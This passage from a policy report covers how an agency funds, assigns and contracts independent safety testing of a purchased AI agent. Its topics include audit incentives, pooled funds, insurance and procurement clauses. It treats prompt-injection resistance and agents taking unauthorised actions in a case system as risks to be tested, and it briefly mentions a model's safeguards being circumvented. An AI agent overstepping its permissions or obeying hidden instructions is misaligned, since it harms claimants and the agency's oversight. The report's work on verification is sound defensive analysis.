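| Staff lack the skill | Officials who can't choose criteria for comparing suppliers | Yes, but hiring and training take time |
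| The contract rules it out | FEMA's existing contract | Not until someone changes the contract |
| The law names another property | Bias audits that leave accuracy unchecked | Yes, if somebody chooses to go beyond the law |

Several of these reasons could explain the gaps in the benefits agency's table. The agency might have the $40,000 for R3 but no record of which group each claimant belongs to. R4 may be missing because the agency can't find skilled attackers, and R6 because the supplier installs updates without notice. The agency should write the reason beside each missing test so that it doesn't ask for a bigger budget when it needs a contract amendment.

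One cause can also hide another. If the agency can never afford R4, it never asks the supplier for permission to attack the system, so it doesn't discover that the supplier would refuse. Lack of skill is especially easy to miss, because officials who have never heard of hidden instructions won't include R4 in the table.

No published study appears to isolate how a budget cap affects which AI safety properties go untested. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of hospital AI, lists limited funding, time and training among the barriers to good oversight. It adds that the studies it covers don't establish whether a lack of capacity causes the other problems. AISI's experiments with computing budgets isolate the effect of spending on the result of a given test, but not on which tests are chosen.

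A suitable experiment wouldn't be expensive, because participants would only have to choose tests, not run them. Researchers could give experienced purchasing teams the same description of an AI system and the same price list for tests, and randomly assign each team a budget of $100,000 or $260,000. If the teams with $100,000 mostly dropped R4, R5 and R6 and the teams with $260,000 kept them, the smaller budget would be the cause. If both groups dropped them, the researchers would have to look for another explanation, such as a lack of skill.

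## Choosing who pays and who picks the tester

The benefits agency's verification table lists the price of each test but not who pays for it. Whoever pays for a test often also chooses the tester, but these are separate decisions. For R5 (no unauthorised actions), the agency could choose an evaluator and bill the supplier, or it could pay for the test itself and accept an evaluator that the supplier recommends. The evaluator has more reason to please the supplier in the second case, even though the agency is paying, because its next job may depend on another recommendation from the supplier.

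The party that pays for a test may not bear its cost. A supplier that has to pay $60,000 for R5 will probably raise its price by about that much. A rule about who pays may therefore affect who controls the test more than it affects who bears the cost.

### Seven arrangements

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | What the tester gains by leniency | What happens when money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
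| The developer pays and chooses | The developer, then its customers | Repeat business | The developer shortens or drops tests |
| The buyer pays and chooses | The buyer | Little, unless the buyer is in a hurry to start | That buyer goes without the test |
| Buyers share a fund | All the members | Little, unless most members want a pass | Every member loses the test at once |
| Developers pay a levy and a separate body assigns testers | Developers, then their customers | Little, unless developers influence that body or offer jobs | The body raises the levy or tests fewer models |
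| A regulator tests and charges fees | Developers, then their customers | Fewer complaints from the companies that fund it | Models wait longer for a decision |
| Taxes fund a public institute | Taxpayers | Political favour, or continued access where access is voluntary | The institute tests fewer models until legislators act |
| An insurer tests | Developers, through premiums | More clients now, but more claims later | The insurer refuses cover, or fails after a disaster |

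Every arrangement puts some pressure on the tester to pass the system. A buyer that has announced a launch date may want that result as much as the supplier does. The arrangements differ in how strong the pressure is and in whether anyone checks the tester's work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on paying and choosing testers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, a court-ordered scheme there required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant hired and paid. The state pollution board recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average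 of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the board's help. They took all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions and put a random half, 233 plants, under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The rules had four parts:

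- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees for each plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

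Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the limit for airborne particles, and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, only 19% were in that band and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

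The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued. For particles, auditors still put 39% of readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

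Plants under the new rules responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by a research network to which the researchers belong, reports this as a 28% cut. The cut was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants made the cuts. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

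The size of the average effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extreme readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

### Why the four parts belong together

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Two comparisons offer some hints, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently repeated became more accurate even at plants under the old rules.

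Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another, and a calculation with invented figures shows how. Suppose an honest but unwelcome report would cost an auditor $3,000 in future business from the plant, and being struck off would cost $10,000. If a false report has a 20% chance of leading to that penalty, the expected cost of lying is $2,000, so lying is still profitable. Random assignment removes the $3,000 gain from lying, so a much smaller chance of detection is enough to deter it. But an assigned auditor whose work nobody checks can keep the fee and invent the readings. A fee below the cost of the work also encourages this, because an honest auditor would lose money.

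More inspections may do less than better incentives. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) gives the same team's preliminary results from a second experiment, which raised government inspections at randomly chosen plants from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The board issued more citations, but costly penalties didn't clearly increase. The estimated fall in pollution was about half that from the audit reform and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

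Honest audits cost more than the old ones. In the journal article, the researchers estimated the full cost of the reform at around $1,300 a plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. Rechecks were a modest part of the cost, at about $180 a plant each year.

From 2015, Gujarat assigned auditors at random through its software and fixed their fees, which the plants pay, but it left out the experiment's on-site checks, in which someone repeats the auditors' readings. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which helped to fund the research, found that the board still wasn't doing these checks four years later. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff and the influence of existing auditors may have contributed. The experiment therefore supports a stronger system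 than the one Gujarat adopted. Two other states considered the model but made no changes.

### How far the result carries over to AI

The same auditors reported differently once the plants could no longer replace them. That finding probably applies to AI evaluators, who depend on developers' goodwill much as auditors depend on plants. But the two cases differ in four important ways.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but few organisations can test the most capable AI models. If a developer had only three possible evaluators, it could stay on good terms with all of them, and choosing one at random would achieve little. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of a large developer would. The benefits agency has an easier task because many firms could run R2 (refusing harmful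 requests).

Checking an evaluator can also be harder than checking a pollution reading, where two people with the same equipment should get similar results. A second evaluator could repeat a fifth of R5's runs for about $7,200 if it could use the existing copy of the case system. But for R4 (resisting hidden instructions), a second team of attackers might find a weakness that an honest first team had missed, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that the first team had been lenient.

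The researchers' longer report mentions another kind of check, from a theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman. An employer can secretly add $20 to a till and see whether the cashier reports the surplus. Doing the same for pollution would mean encouraging plants to pollute more, which Duflo and colleagues consider impractical. It is much easier with software, because the agency could plant a known weakness in the test copy of its agent and see whether R4's testers report it. Testers who miss it may be careless or unskilled rather than lenient, but the agency would want to know that too.

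Penalties are a third difference. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution because an honest report could lead the board to close them. If an AI supplier faces no penalty after a bad report, more honest reporting may not make its system safer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation and similarly concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make the makers of algorithms accountable.

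An evaluator assigned to a developer may see unreleased models and confidential code, so the developer could fairly object to one that also works for a rival or has poor security. Allowing the developer to reject one name from each draw would deal with most such cases without giving it back the choice of evaluator.

Someone would have to run the draw that assigns testers. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes AI researcher Deborah Raji's idea of an independent board that would certify auditors and set audit standards, supported by a national incident reporting system for prioritizing audits. Such a board could also run the draw. The incident reports would be most useful when there wasn't enough money to test everything.

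### A pooled fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose an arrangement close to the one in Gujarat. The leading AI companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, this came to about $10 million to $50 million per company, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the fees large US companies pay their financial auditors.

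An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would approve evaluation methods and set minimum standards for assessors, including a record of red-teaming and good security. Assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

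Their main historical example is the collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and overlooked signs of fraud. A common fund would remove that kind of financial dependence. It would also help small evaluators, which can't easily refuse a large client and otherwise rely on unpredictable philanthropy.

The plan asks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to gather the founding members and provide the initial funding. That could get a fund started quickly, but a company that dislikes an assessor's findings could stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but it would require a law, and the companies would have less say over how the fund was run.

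Under this formula, a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending of its own, and could pay less than a rival whose models are no more dangerous. A charge based on the computing used to train and run models would deal with this problem. Contributions would also fall in a downturn, when models already in use would still need testing. A reserve built up in good years would help cover the shortfall.

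A single fund also means that if its managers approve a poor method, every company gets a poor assessment, whereas separate buyers might have tried several methods. The plan doesn't include rechecks like those in Gujarat, although it mentions the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews important work. Spending a tenth of the fund's money on repeat tests and planted weaknesses would make its reports much easier to trust.

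### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would let developers choose and pay their own testers, but only from an approved group. A government would set safety goals and license private companies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this idea, calling it "regulatory markets". The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version that the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

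Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their methods faster than an agency can rewrite its rules. Competition should also encourage them to improve. Sexton (2026) adds in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, that private verifiers could protect decisions from political interference. A developer that needs a certificate must pay the fee even when money is short, but it can look for a cheaper verifier.

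Weil (2026), a law professor, objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that competition would make verifiers lenient. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. If a certificate also protected a developer from lawsuits, the developer would concentrate on whatever earned it and have less reason to reduce other risks. Weil's example of such protection was California's SB 813, which he reported had failed. But the state enacted the bill in September as a voluntary framework that requires verifiers to be independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

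Supporters reply that a government can revoke the licence of a verifier that passes too many systems. Weil answers that a government able to judge verifiers' work would hardly need verifiers. That is overstated, because checking a sample of tests takes much less work than doing them all. In Gujarat, outside colleges did the rechecking, so the board needed money for rechecks more than it needed its own experts. But the licensing body would need that money every year, and Gujarat's experience suggests that rechecks are easy to postpone.

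Other safeguards reduce what a verifier gains by being lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to a company under audit, and a waiting period for people who move between the auditor and the company. They would also bar lead auditors from holding direct financial stakes in the companies they audit. This could exclude many of the best-qualified people, since many experts own shares in the leading developers. As a compromise, recent employees could do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. These rules are all worth having, but a verifier that follows them all still has to persuade the developer to hire it again. A licensing law could solve that problem by assigning verifiers to developers, without changing the rest of the proposal.

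### Compulsory insurance

Weil would replace the licensed verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others, and insurers would assess the risk before setting a price. Developers would pay for the assessment through their premiums. The insurer would choose any outside tester, and the tester would answer to the insurer, which loses money if the assessment is wrong.

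The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, without judging which models are safe. An insurer could monitor a developer during the year and make cover depend on the developer fixing problems.

Much of the case rests on history. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who needed to know how dangerous electrical equipment was. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil argues that this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. An AI system, however, may attack a company that bought nothing from its developer. Weil thinks a closer parallel is the US institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Car insurers fund it because they pay for the accidents.

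Insurance has some of the same weaknesses as private verification. An insurer that underprices risk gains clients immediately and may not face the claims for years, by which time its managers may have left. Weil accepts that insurers assess risk well only under good rules, including requirements that insurers hold enough capital behind each policy and that insured companies bear part of every loss.

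An insurer also cares only about harm that leads to successful claims. Few people who get wrong advice from the benefits agent will sue, so the supplier's insurer would have little reason to pay for R1 (accurate advice) or R3 (equal error rates across groups). It would have more reason to pay for R4, since leaked files can lead to lawsuits. Koivula and Tlaie see a role for insurance in the long run, but think it needs liability laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm.

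AI changes faster than most things companies insure. Weil answers that policies usually last a year and would cover a developer's whole operation, including ordinary updates. A large new training run or the release of a model's weights would lead the insurer to reassess the risk. This answer is reasonable, provided the developer has to report such changes promptly.

### Can insurers price rare catastrophes?

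Insurers can price a risk without good data. Weil points out that they insured satellite launches before there was a history of satellite losses. They can charge more when they are unsure, which rewards a developer for making its systems easier to assess. Suppose an insurer offers $10 billion of cover against a catastrophe and thinks the yearly chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected claim is between $100,000 and $10 million a year, and a cautious insurer will base its premium on the higher figure. But a developer that has made its models safer will pay less only if it has evidence that lowers the insurer's estimate, and such evidence is hard to produce for a very rare event.

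A larger problem is that an insurer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but an insurer with $10 billion of capital expects to lose only $1 million. The payer's share of the harm, *s* in the inequality from the first section, is therefore 1%. The insurer would refuse to pay for a $2 million test even if it were certain to remove the danger.

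Weil concedes most of this. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than private insurers could cover, and says premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks. He also wants public oversight for those risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. All the leading developers could share the cost of a disaster that any one of them caused, as US nuclear operators do. The government could also pay part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. Sharing losses between developers would raise *s* for the group and give each company a reason to watch the others. Government support alone would leave the insurer's share as small as before.

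He also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary insurance claims, such as containing models during tests and guarding them against theft, reduce the danger of catastrophe too. This is convincing for failures like the Hugging Face break-in, where a smaller accident can reveal the same faults as a large one, but less so for help with biological weapons, where there may be no small claims to learn from. Compulsory insurance therefore looks like a good way to pay for testing against common and costly failures, but a poor substitute for public testing against the worst ones.

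### Public testing, paid for by fees or taxes

Sexton wants a compulsory review of every leading model before release. Under one of his two main options, the US government's own testing institute would decide whether a model is safe to release. Its testers wouldn't need repeat business from developers, and they could use classified information more easily than a private company could.

A public tester can still face pressure. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after another company found a way around its safeguards. Officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton uses the episode to argue for a predictable process, but he admits that giving a government body power over releases could make political interference easier. Government reviews can also be slow, while developers release new models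 every few months.

He puts the American institute's budget at $15 million a year, citing the think tank IFP. AP's lower figure of $10 million implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. The British institute's £5 million contract for an outside research partner would have used up a large part of the American budget on either estimate. Sexton calls for at least $100 million a year, even if private verifiers did most of the testing, because somebody has to develop the standards they apply. The European Union's code of practice places some of the cost on developers by setting out when they must arrange independent assessments.

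Taxes are a fair source for this money where the public would suffer from a failure. But legislators can cut the budget in any year, and an institute that relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily may be reluctant to upset them. Fees would make developers pay and would raise more money as more models arrived. A regulator funded by fees may feel pressure to satisfy the companies that pay them, so the fee should be the same whether a model passes or fails. Developers should also pay it every year instead of at each release, because otherwise income would drop when releases slowed, even though models already in use would still need retests.

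### When buyers share a test

None of these arrangements for developers would test how the benefits agent behaves with the agency's own documents and records. The agency can pay for that test itself and choose the tester. Some evidence from finance suggests that a tester is stricter when the user of the result pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two raters that covered the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the rater paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

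But many buyers may be paying for the same evidence. Suppose 20 agencies use the same supplier's agent with the same model and instructions. If each spends $70,000 on R2 and R4, they pay $1.4 million in total. One shared round would cost $70,000, or $3,500 an agency.

Each agency may still wait for another to pay. In the earlier table ranking the tests, R2 and R4 together prevented $100,000 of expected harm at one agency. An agency that pays for them gains $30,000 after the cost of the tests, whether it is on its own or in a group. But in a group, it gains the full $100,000 if another agency pays and the supplier fixes the fault for everyone.

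Suppose the agencies can't coordinate and each decides to pay with the same probability *x*. An agency has no reason to prefer paying or waiting when

30,000 = 100,000 × (1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁹),

where the part in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one of the other 19 pays. This gives an *x* of about 1.9%. The chance that nobody pays is then (1 − *x*)²⁰, or about 69%. Any of these agencies would have bought the tests if it had been the only customer. Real officials can telephone one another, so the figure isn't a forecast, but it shows how a larger group can end up with less testing.

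Collecting the money before anyone can see who will volunteer avoids this. A central purchasing body could add $3,500 to each agency's order and hire the testers. The supplier could instead include the charge in its price, as long as the agencies chose the tester. Agencies that join later should pay the same share, or agencies would have a reason to wait.

Sharing also makes more thorough testing worthwhile. R4's testers had a 50% chance of finding a defect. A second, independent team would raise this to 75% and prevent another $45,000 of expected harm at each agency. That doesn't justify the second team's $60,000 cost for one agency, but it easily does for 20. A second team would also reduce the main danger of a shared test, which is that all 20 agencies rely on it when it has missed a flaw.

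The other tests are harder to share:

- R1 depends on each agency's benefit rules. An answer that is correct in one place may be wrong in another.
- R3 depends on who the claimants are. Equal error rates in a city with few recent immigrants reveal little about a city with many.
- R5 depends on what the agent can do in each agency's case system. An agent that behaves well with permission only to read records may not do so once it can change them.

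Even R4 needs some local testing if an agency has connected the agent to its own tools. Forty hours of test attacks on those connections would cost $6,000 at the $150 hourly rate assumed earlier.

### Payers and testers for the benefits agency

The agency can now complete its table. R6 repeats R1 and R2 after each of four updates, so half of it is local and half can be shared.

| | Tester | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Cost for this agency |
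|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Benefits officers who had no part in the purchase | The agency | The agency | $10,000 |
| R2 | One outside team | The 20 agencies together | The 20 agencies | $500 |
| R3 | Outside reviewers | The agency | The agency | $40,000 |
| R4 | One outside team of attackers | The 20 agencies together | The 20 agencies | $3,000 |
| R5 | An outside evaluator | The agency | The agency, but the supplier pays for repeats after a failure | $60,000 |
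| R6 | The testers for R1 and R2 | As for R1 and R2 | The supplier | $42,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **$155,500** |

Sharing cuts the $260,000 total by about 40%, not counting any local attacks for R4. It also eases the problem with the $100,000 cap. R3 and R5 alone used up that budget, but the agency could now add R2 and R4 for another $3,500.

The supplier pays for R6 because it decides when to update the agent. It will probably recover the $42,000 through its price, but it will still have a reason to combine small updates. Combining them saves money on retests but could delay an urgent security repair, so the agencies should pay for retests after urgent repairs.

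## Writing a funded duty to verify into the contract

The benefits agency's table now gives each requirement a test, a pass mark, a tester, a price and a payer. It is still only a plan, because the supplier doesn't have to wait for the results and the agency doesn't have to buy the tests. A contract can create both duties. The drafting steps below are in order because most depend on an earlier one.

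### Attach the table and put money behind it

The agency should put the verification table in the contract document that prevails when two parts conflict. The table also needs a record of the system it applies to. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a guide for agencies that buy AI, recommends a dated record connecting the supplier's general documents to the exact service under test. For the benefits agent, that record would list the model version, its instructions, its tools and what it may do in the case system. Without this record, the supplier could pass R5 (no unauthorised actions) with one version and install another.

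The next step is to put a price for every test that affects acceptance into the base contract, the part the agency must pay for without placing a further order. After the agency shares R2 (refusing harmful requests) and R4 (resisting hidden instructions) with other buyers, its cost for R1 to R5 is $113,500. The supplier pays for R6. Outside evaluators may work under separate contracts, but the agency should sign those no later than the supplier's, so that acceptance doesn't depend on a tester nobody has hired.

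### Name the tester and the access

The contract should name each tester and a substitute, and list what the tester needs. For R5, that includes the copy of the case system, complete logs and capacity for at least 60 runs a day, enough to finish 600 runs in ten working days. R4's testers need written permission to attack the agent, and both teams need someone at the supplier who will answer technical questions promptly.

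TAIRC points out that an independent tester can still use unrepresentative cases or the wrong measure. The agency should therefore record who designed each test as well as who ran it, and ask someone who knows the benefit rules to review the cases before the first run.

### Decide in advance what to cut

Money for testing may run short after the parties sign. By then, whoever chooses what to cut may have a good idea which tests will produce unfavorable results. The contract should therefore set the order of cuts, ranking the tests by the harm they are expected to prevent. It should also specify the smallest version of each test that is still worth running.

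If the $100,000 cap remains, the agency is $13,500 short. Funding R5 and R3 (equal error rates across groups) in full would leave nothing for R4, which now costs the agency only $3,000 and prevents $90,000 of expected harm. The agency could instead cut R5 from 600 runs to 375, which would save the missing $13,500 and let it fund all five tests.

On the earlier figures, the shorter R5 would find a defect about 63% of the time instead of 80%. The five tests together would still prevent about $374,000 of expected harm, compared with $280,000 for R5 and R3 alone. But the agency would have weaker evidence about unauthorised actions, because 375 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.8% on their rate instead of 0.5%.

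### Make a named official sign for each gap

Someone should have to accept that weaker evidence in writing. According to TAIRC, the White House memorandum M-25-21 already requires testing before deployment and a signed acceptance of risk when federal agencies use AI in ways that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A contract can apply the same idea to every row of the table.

The official's statement should name the untested requirement, the reason it is untested, the estimated harm and the deadline for the test. It should also restrict the system until the test is done. For example, if the agency postpones R5, the agent may read records but not change them. The official should be senior enough to delay the launch and should not be the person who promised the launch date. Requiring a signature ensures that a test is dropped only if someone decides to drop it, although it doesn't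 make the agent any safer.

### Tie acceptance and payment to the results

The system should count as accepted only when the agency confirms in writing that it has passed the tests in the table. The agency needs a deadline for this, or the supplier could wait months for its money because the benefits officers who mark R1 (accurate advice) were busy. If the agency misses the deadline, the supplier should get more time or more money, but the system should still not count as accepted.

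The agency could pay for each stage of the installation and hold back part of the price until the tests are complete. It could instead pay nothing until acceptance, but a small supplier might not be able to finance the work on those terms.

### Allow time for repairs, then stop paying

If the agent fails a test, the supplier needs a cure period, a fixed time to repair the fault. Thirty days and one new round of tests, at the supplier's expense, would be reasonable for R5. The contract should limit the number of rounds, because a faulty agent will eventually pass by luck if it is retested enough times. After a second failure, the agency should be able to reject the system and recover what it has paid.

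If the service fails a retest after acceptance, the agency should be able to suspend the affected function and stop paying for it. If the agency had to keep paying during a suspension, the supplier would have little reason to repair the fault quickly. The whole service costs about $5,500 a day, so a supplier that took 30 days to repair a fault that stopped the whole service would lose about $164,000.

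### Decide who sees the results

The agency and the supplier should receive the records of every run at the same time, including runs the tester abandoned. R1 needs an exception because the agency will want to reuse the questions, so the supplier should see examples of wrong answers but not the full set of questions.

Other agencies that share R4 need its report immediately, since they run the same agent. The public can have a summary after the supplier has fixed any weakness that an attacker could exploit. If the contract doesn't set these terms, the supplier may treat the report as confidential, and another agency may pay to discover the same fault.

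### A sample clause for R5

Put together, the terms for R5 might read as follows:

> Before acceptance, the evaluator named in the table will complete 600 runs of R5 on the system described in the configuration record. The agency will pay for the first round. The supplier will give the evaluator full logs and capacity for at least 60 runs a day. If the agent takes an unauthorised action in any run, the supplier will have 30 days to repair the fault and will pay for one new round. If the agent fails again, the agency may reject the system and recover all payments. The evaluator will send the records of every run to both parties on the same day. The agent may not change any record until the agency's deputy director confirms in writing that it has passed.

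This clause is so strict that even an agent that oversteps only once in 1,000 runs would fail both rounds about one time in five. The parties could instead allow one unauthorised action in 950 runs. That keeps the upper bound at 0.5% but raises the agent's chance of passing a round from 55% to about 75%. The extra 350 runs would cost $21,000, which may be less than a careful supplier would add to its price for the risk of rejection.

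### Five tools and the inconclusive test

A test can end without a clear result. Suppose the evaluator completes R5's 600 runs without seeing an unauthorised action, but a fault destroys the logs of 200 of them. The remaining 400 give an upper bound of 0.75%, so the agent hasn't failed, but the agency doesn't have the evidence it paid for. The next step depends on the tool the contract uses.

| Tool | What the supplier can lose | If the test is inconclusive |
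|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | The sale | The system waits |
| Withheld payment | Part of the price | The agency keeps the money but may already be using the system |
| Ring-fenced test fund | Nothing directly | The fund pays for more runs until it is empty |
| Warranty | The cost of repairs or a refund | The supplier keeps its money unless the agency proves a defect |
| First article testing | The rest of the order | An official can approve on conditions or disapprove |

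An acceptance test protects the agency most, provided the agency can manage without the system while it waits. The contract should make whoever caused the problem pay for the repeat test. Here, that is the supplier if its software lost the logs, and the evaluator if its equipment did.

Withheld payment works only if the agency holds back enough. Let *W* be the amount withheld, *K* the cost of a repair and *g* the amount by which the repair raises the chance of passing. A supplier that considers only this contract will make the repair when

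*g* × *W* > *K*.

If a $50,000 repair would raise the chance of passing R5 from 60% to 90%, the agency has to withhold more than about $167,000 to make the repair worth paying for. Withholding 10% of the $2 million price would be enough, but 5% would not. The agency should tie the money to R4 and R5 as well as the cheap tests, or it will encourage the developer to neglect unmeasured work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

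A ring-fenced fund is money that the agency can spend only on tests, so overruns elsewhere in the project can't use it up. The benefits agency might set aside the $113,500 for R1 to R5 and another $36,000 for one repeat of R5 in the existing copy of the case system. The agency should keep any money left over, because a supplier that could keep it would gain whenever a test wasn't run. A fund pays for evidence but gives the supplier no reason to act on it, so the agency has to combine the fund with another tool.

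Under a warranty, the supplier promises that the system will keep meeting its requirements for a stated period and repairs it for free if it doesn't. A warranty is useful for failures too rare for testers to find. An agent that oversteps once in 1,000 runs may well pass R5, but it would overstep about 100 times in a year of 100,000 conversations. But the agency has to notice and prove those cases, so it also needs logs and someone to read them.

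### First article testing

In first article testing, a contractor submits an early unit, such as the first of 500 pumps, and the government approves it before the contractor delivers the rest. This is the closest that ordinary US purchasing rules come to a funded duty to verify. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has one standard clause for tests by the contractor and another for tests by the government. The CFR's *First Article Approval—Contractor Testing* (1989), the first of these, requires the contractor to announce the time and place of the tests in advance so that officials can watch.

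The clause for government tests, the FAR's *First Article Approval-Government Testing* (1989), works step by step:

1. The contractor delivers the unit by a fixed date, and the government has a fixed number of days to approve it, approve it on conditions or disapprove it.
2. A conditional approval must state what the contractor still has to do, and a disapproval must give reasons.
3. After a disapproval, the government can ask for another unit, and the contractor pays for the further tests.
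4. A disapproval counts as a failure to deliver, so the government can end the contract for default.
5. If the government is late, the contractor can claim more time or a higher price.

A contractor that buys materials or starts production before the government approves the unit normally does so at its own risk. Later units must still meet the specification after approval.

The accompanying rules, in the FAR's *First Article Testing and Approval*, also require the request for bids to describe the tests, and they allow the government to count its own testing costs when it compares offers. Suppose one supplier offers the benefits agency an agent for $2 million that costs $60,000 to test, while another offers one for $1.95 million that costs $180,000 to test because its logs are hard to read. With testing included, the first offer is cheaper, at $2.06 million compared with $2.13 million.

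Several of the reasons for first article testing listed in the rules fit an AI agent well. The contractor may never have supplied the product to the government, the processes or specifications may have changed, or the specification may describe performance instead of design. But the rules don't normally require such testing for products sold on the commercial market, where most agencies buy AI.

Software also differs from pumps because every copy is the same. An AI agent's results vary with where it is used, so the equivalent of testing an early pump is testing the agent in one office first. The benefits agency could run the agent in one of its ten offices, complete R1 to R5 there, and only then commit to paying for the other nine. It would need to write these terms itself, and the first office should not have unusually simple cases.

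### M-26-04 ties payment to documents

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set federal rules for buying large language models. Vought heads the White House budget office, and the document is the memorandum M-26-04, which requires contracts to address truthfulness and political neutrality. When an agency asks for bids, it must request at least four things:

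- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the model;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report bad answers.

None of these requires anyone to run a new test. A card often includes benchmark scores, but the developer already has those, and they describe the model rather than the installed system. An agency may also ask for more, such as the methods and results of the supplier's own bias tests or its use of red-teaming. These requests are optional and should concern truthfulness and neutrality, so they would reveal little about R5.

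Under the memorandum, agencies should identify the relevant information requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that a breach could also make a supplier liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. It also notes that the memorandum doesn't bar agencies from buying any particular model.

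Materiality makes suppliers more likely to report honestly, but it can discourage testing, because a supplier that never tests has no bad results to disclose. A contract can remove that advantage only by making the test itself material to payment. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, so an agency that wants lasting duties should write them into its own contracts.

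The Defense Department issued its version on 20 October 2026, with three templates for buyers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to break the principles. The process therefore relies on someone noticing a bad answer rather than on planned testing.

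### The Energy Department asks for tests

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), instructions to its contracting staff under the same memorandum, requires considerably more. AI systems must undergo validation testing for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness before the department uses them. Requests for bids should include minimum accuracy and performance thresholds. Before requesting bids, the office that wants the system has to assess its likely impact, and the riskiest systems need legal and cybersecurity reviews and written agreement from the department's chief AI officer.

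The contract clause is narrower than the instructions around it. It requires the contractor to test for bias and to verify every year that the system still follows the two principles. The contractor must describe any red-teaming it has done if the department asks, but the clause doesn't require it to do any. R4 and R5 would therefore depend on the validation tests in the instructions. The instructions don't specify who performs or pays for those tests.

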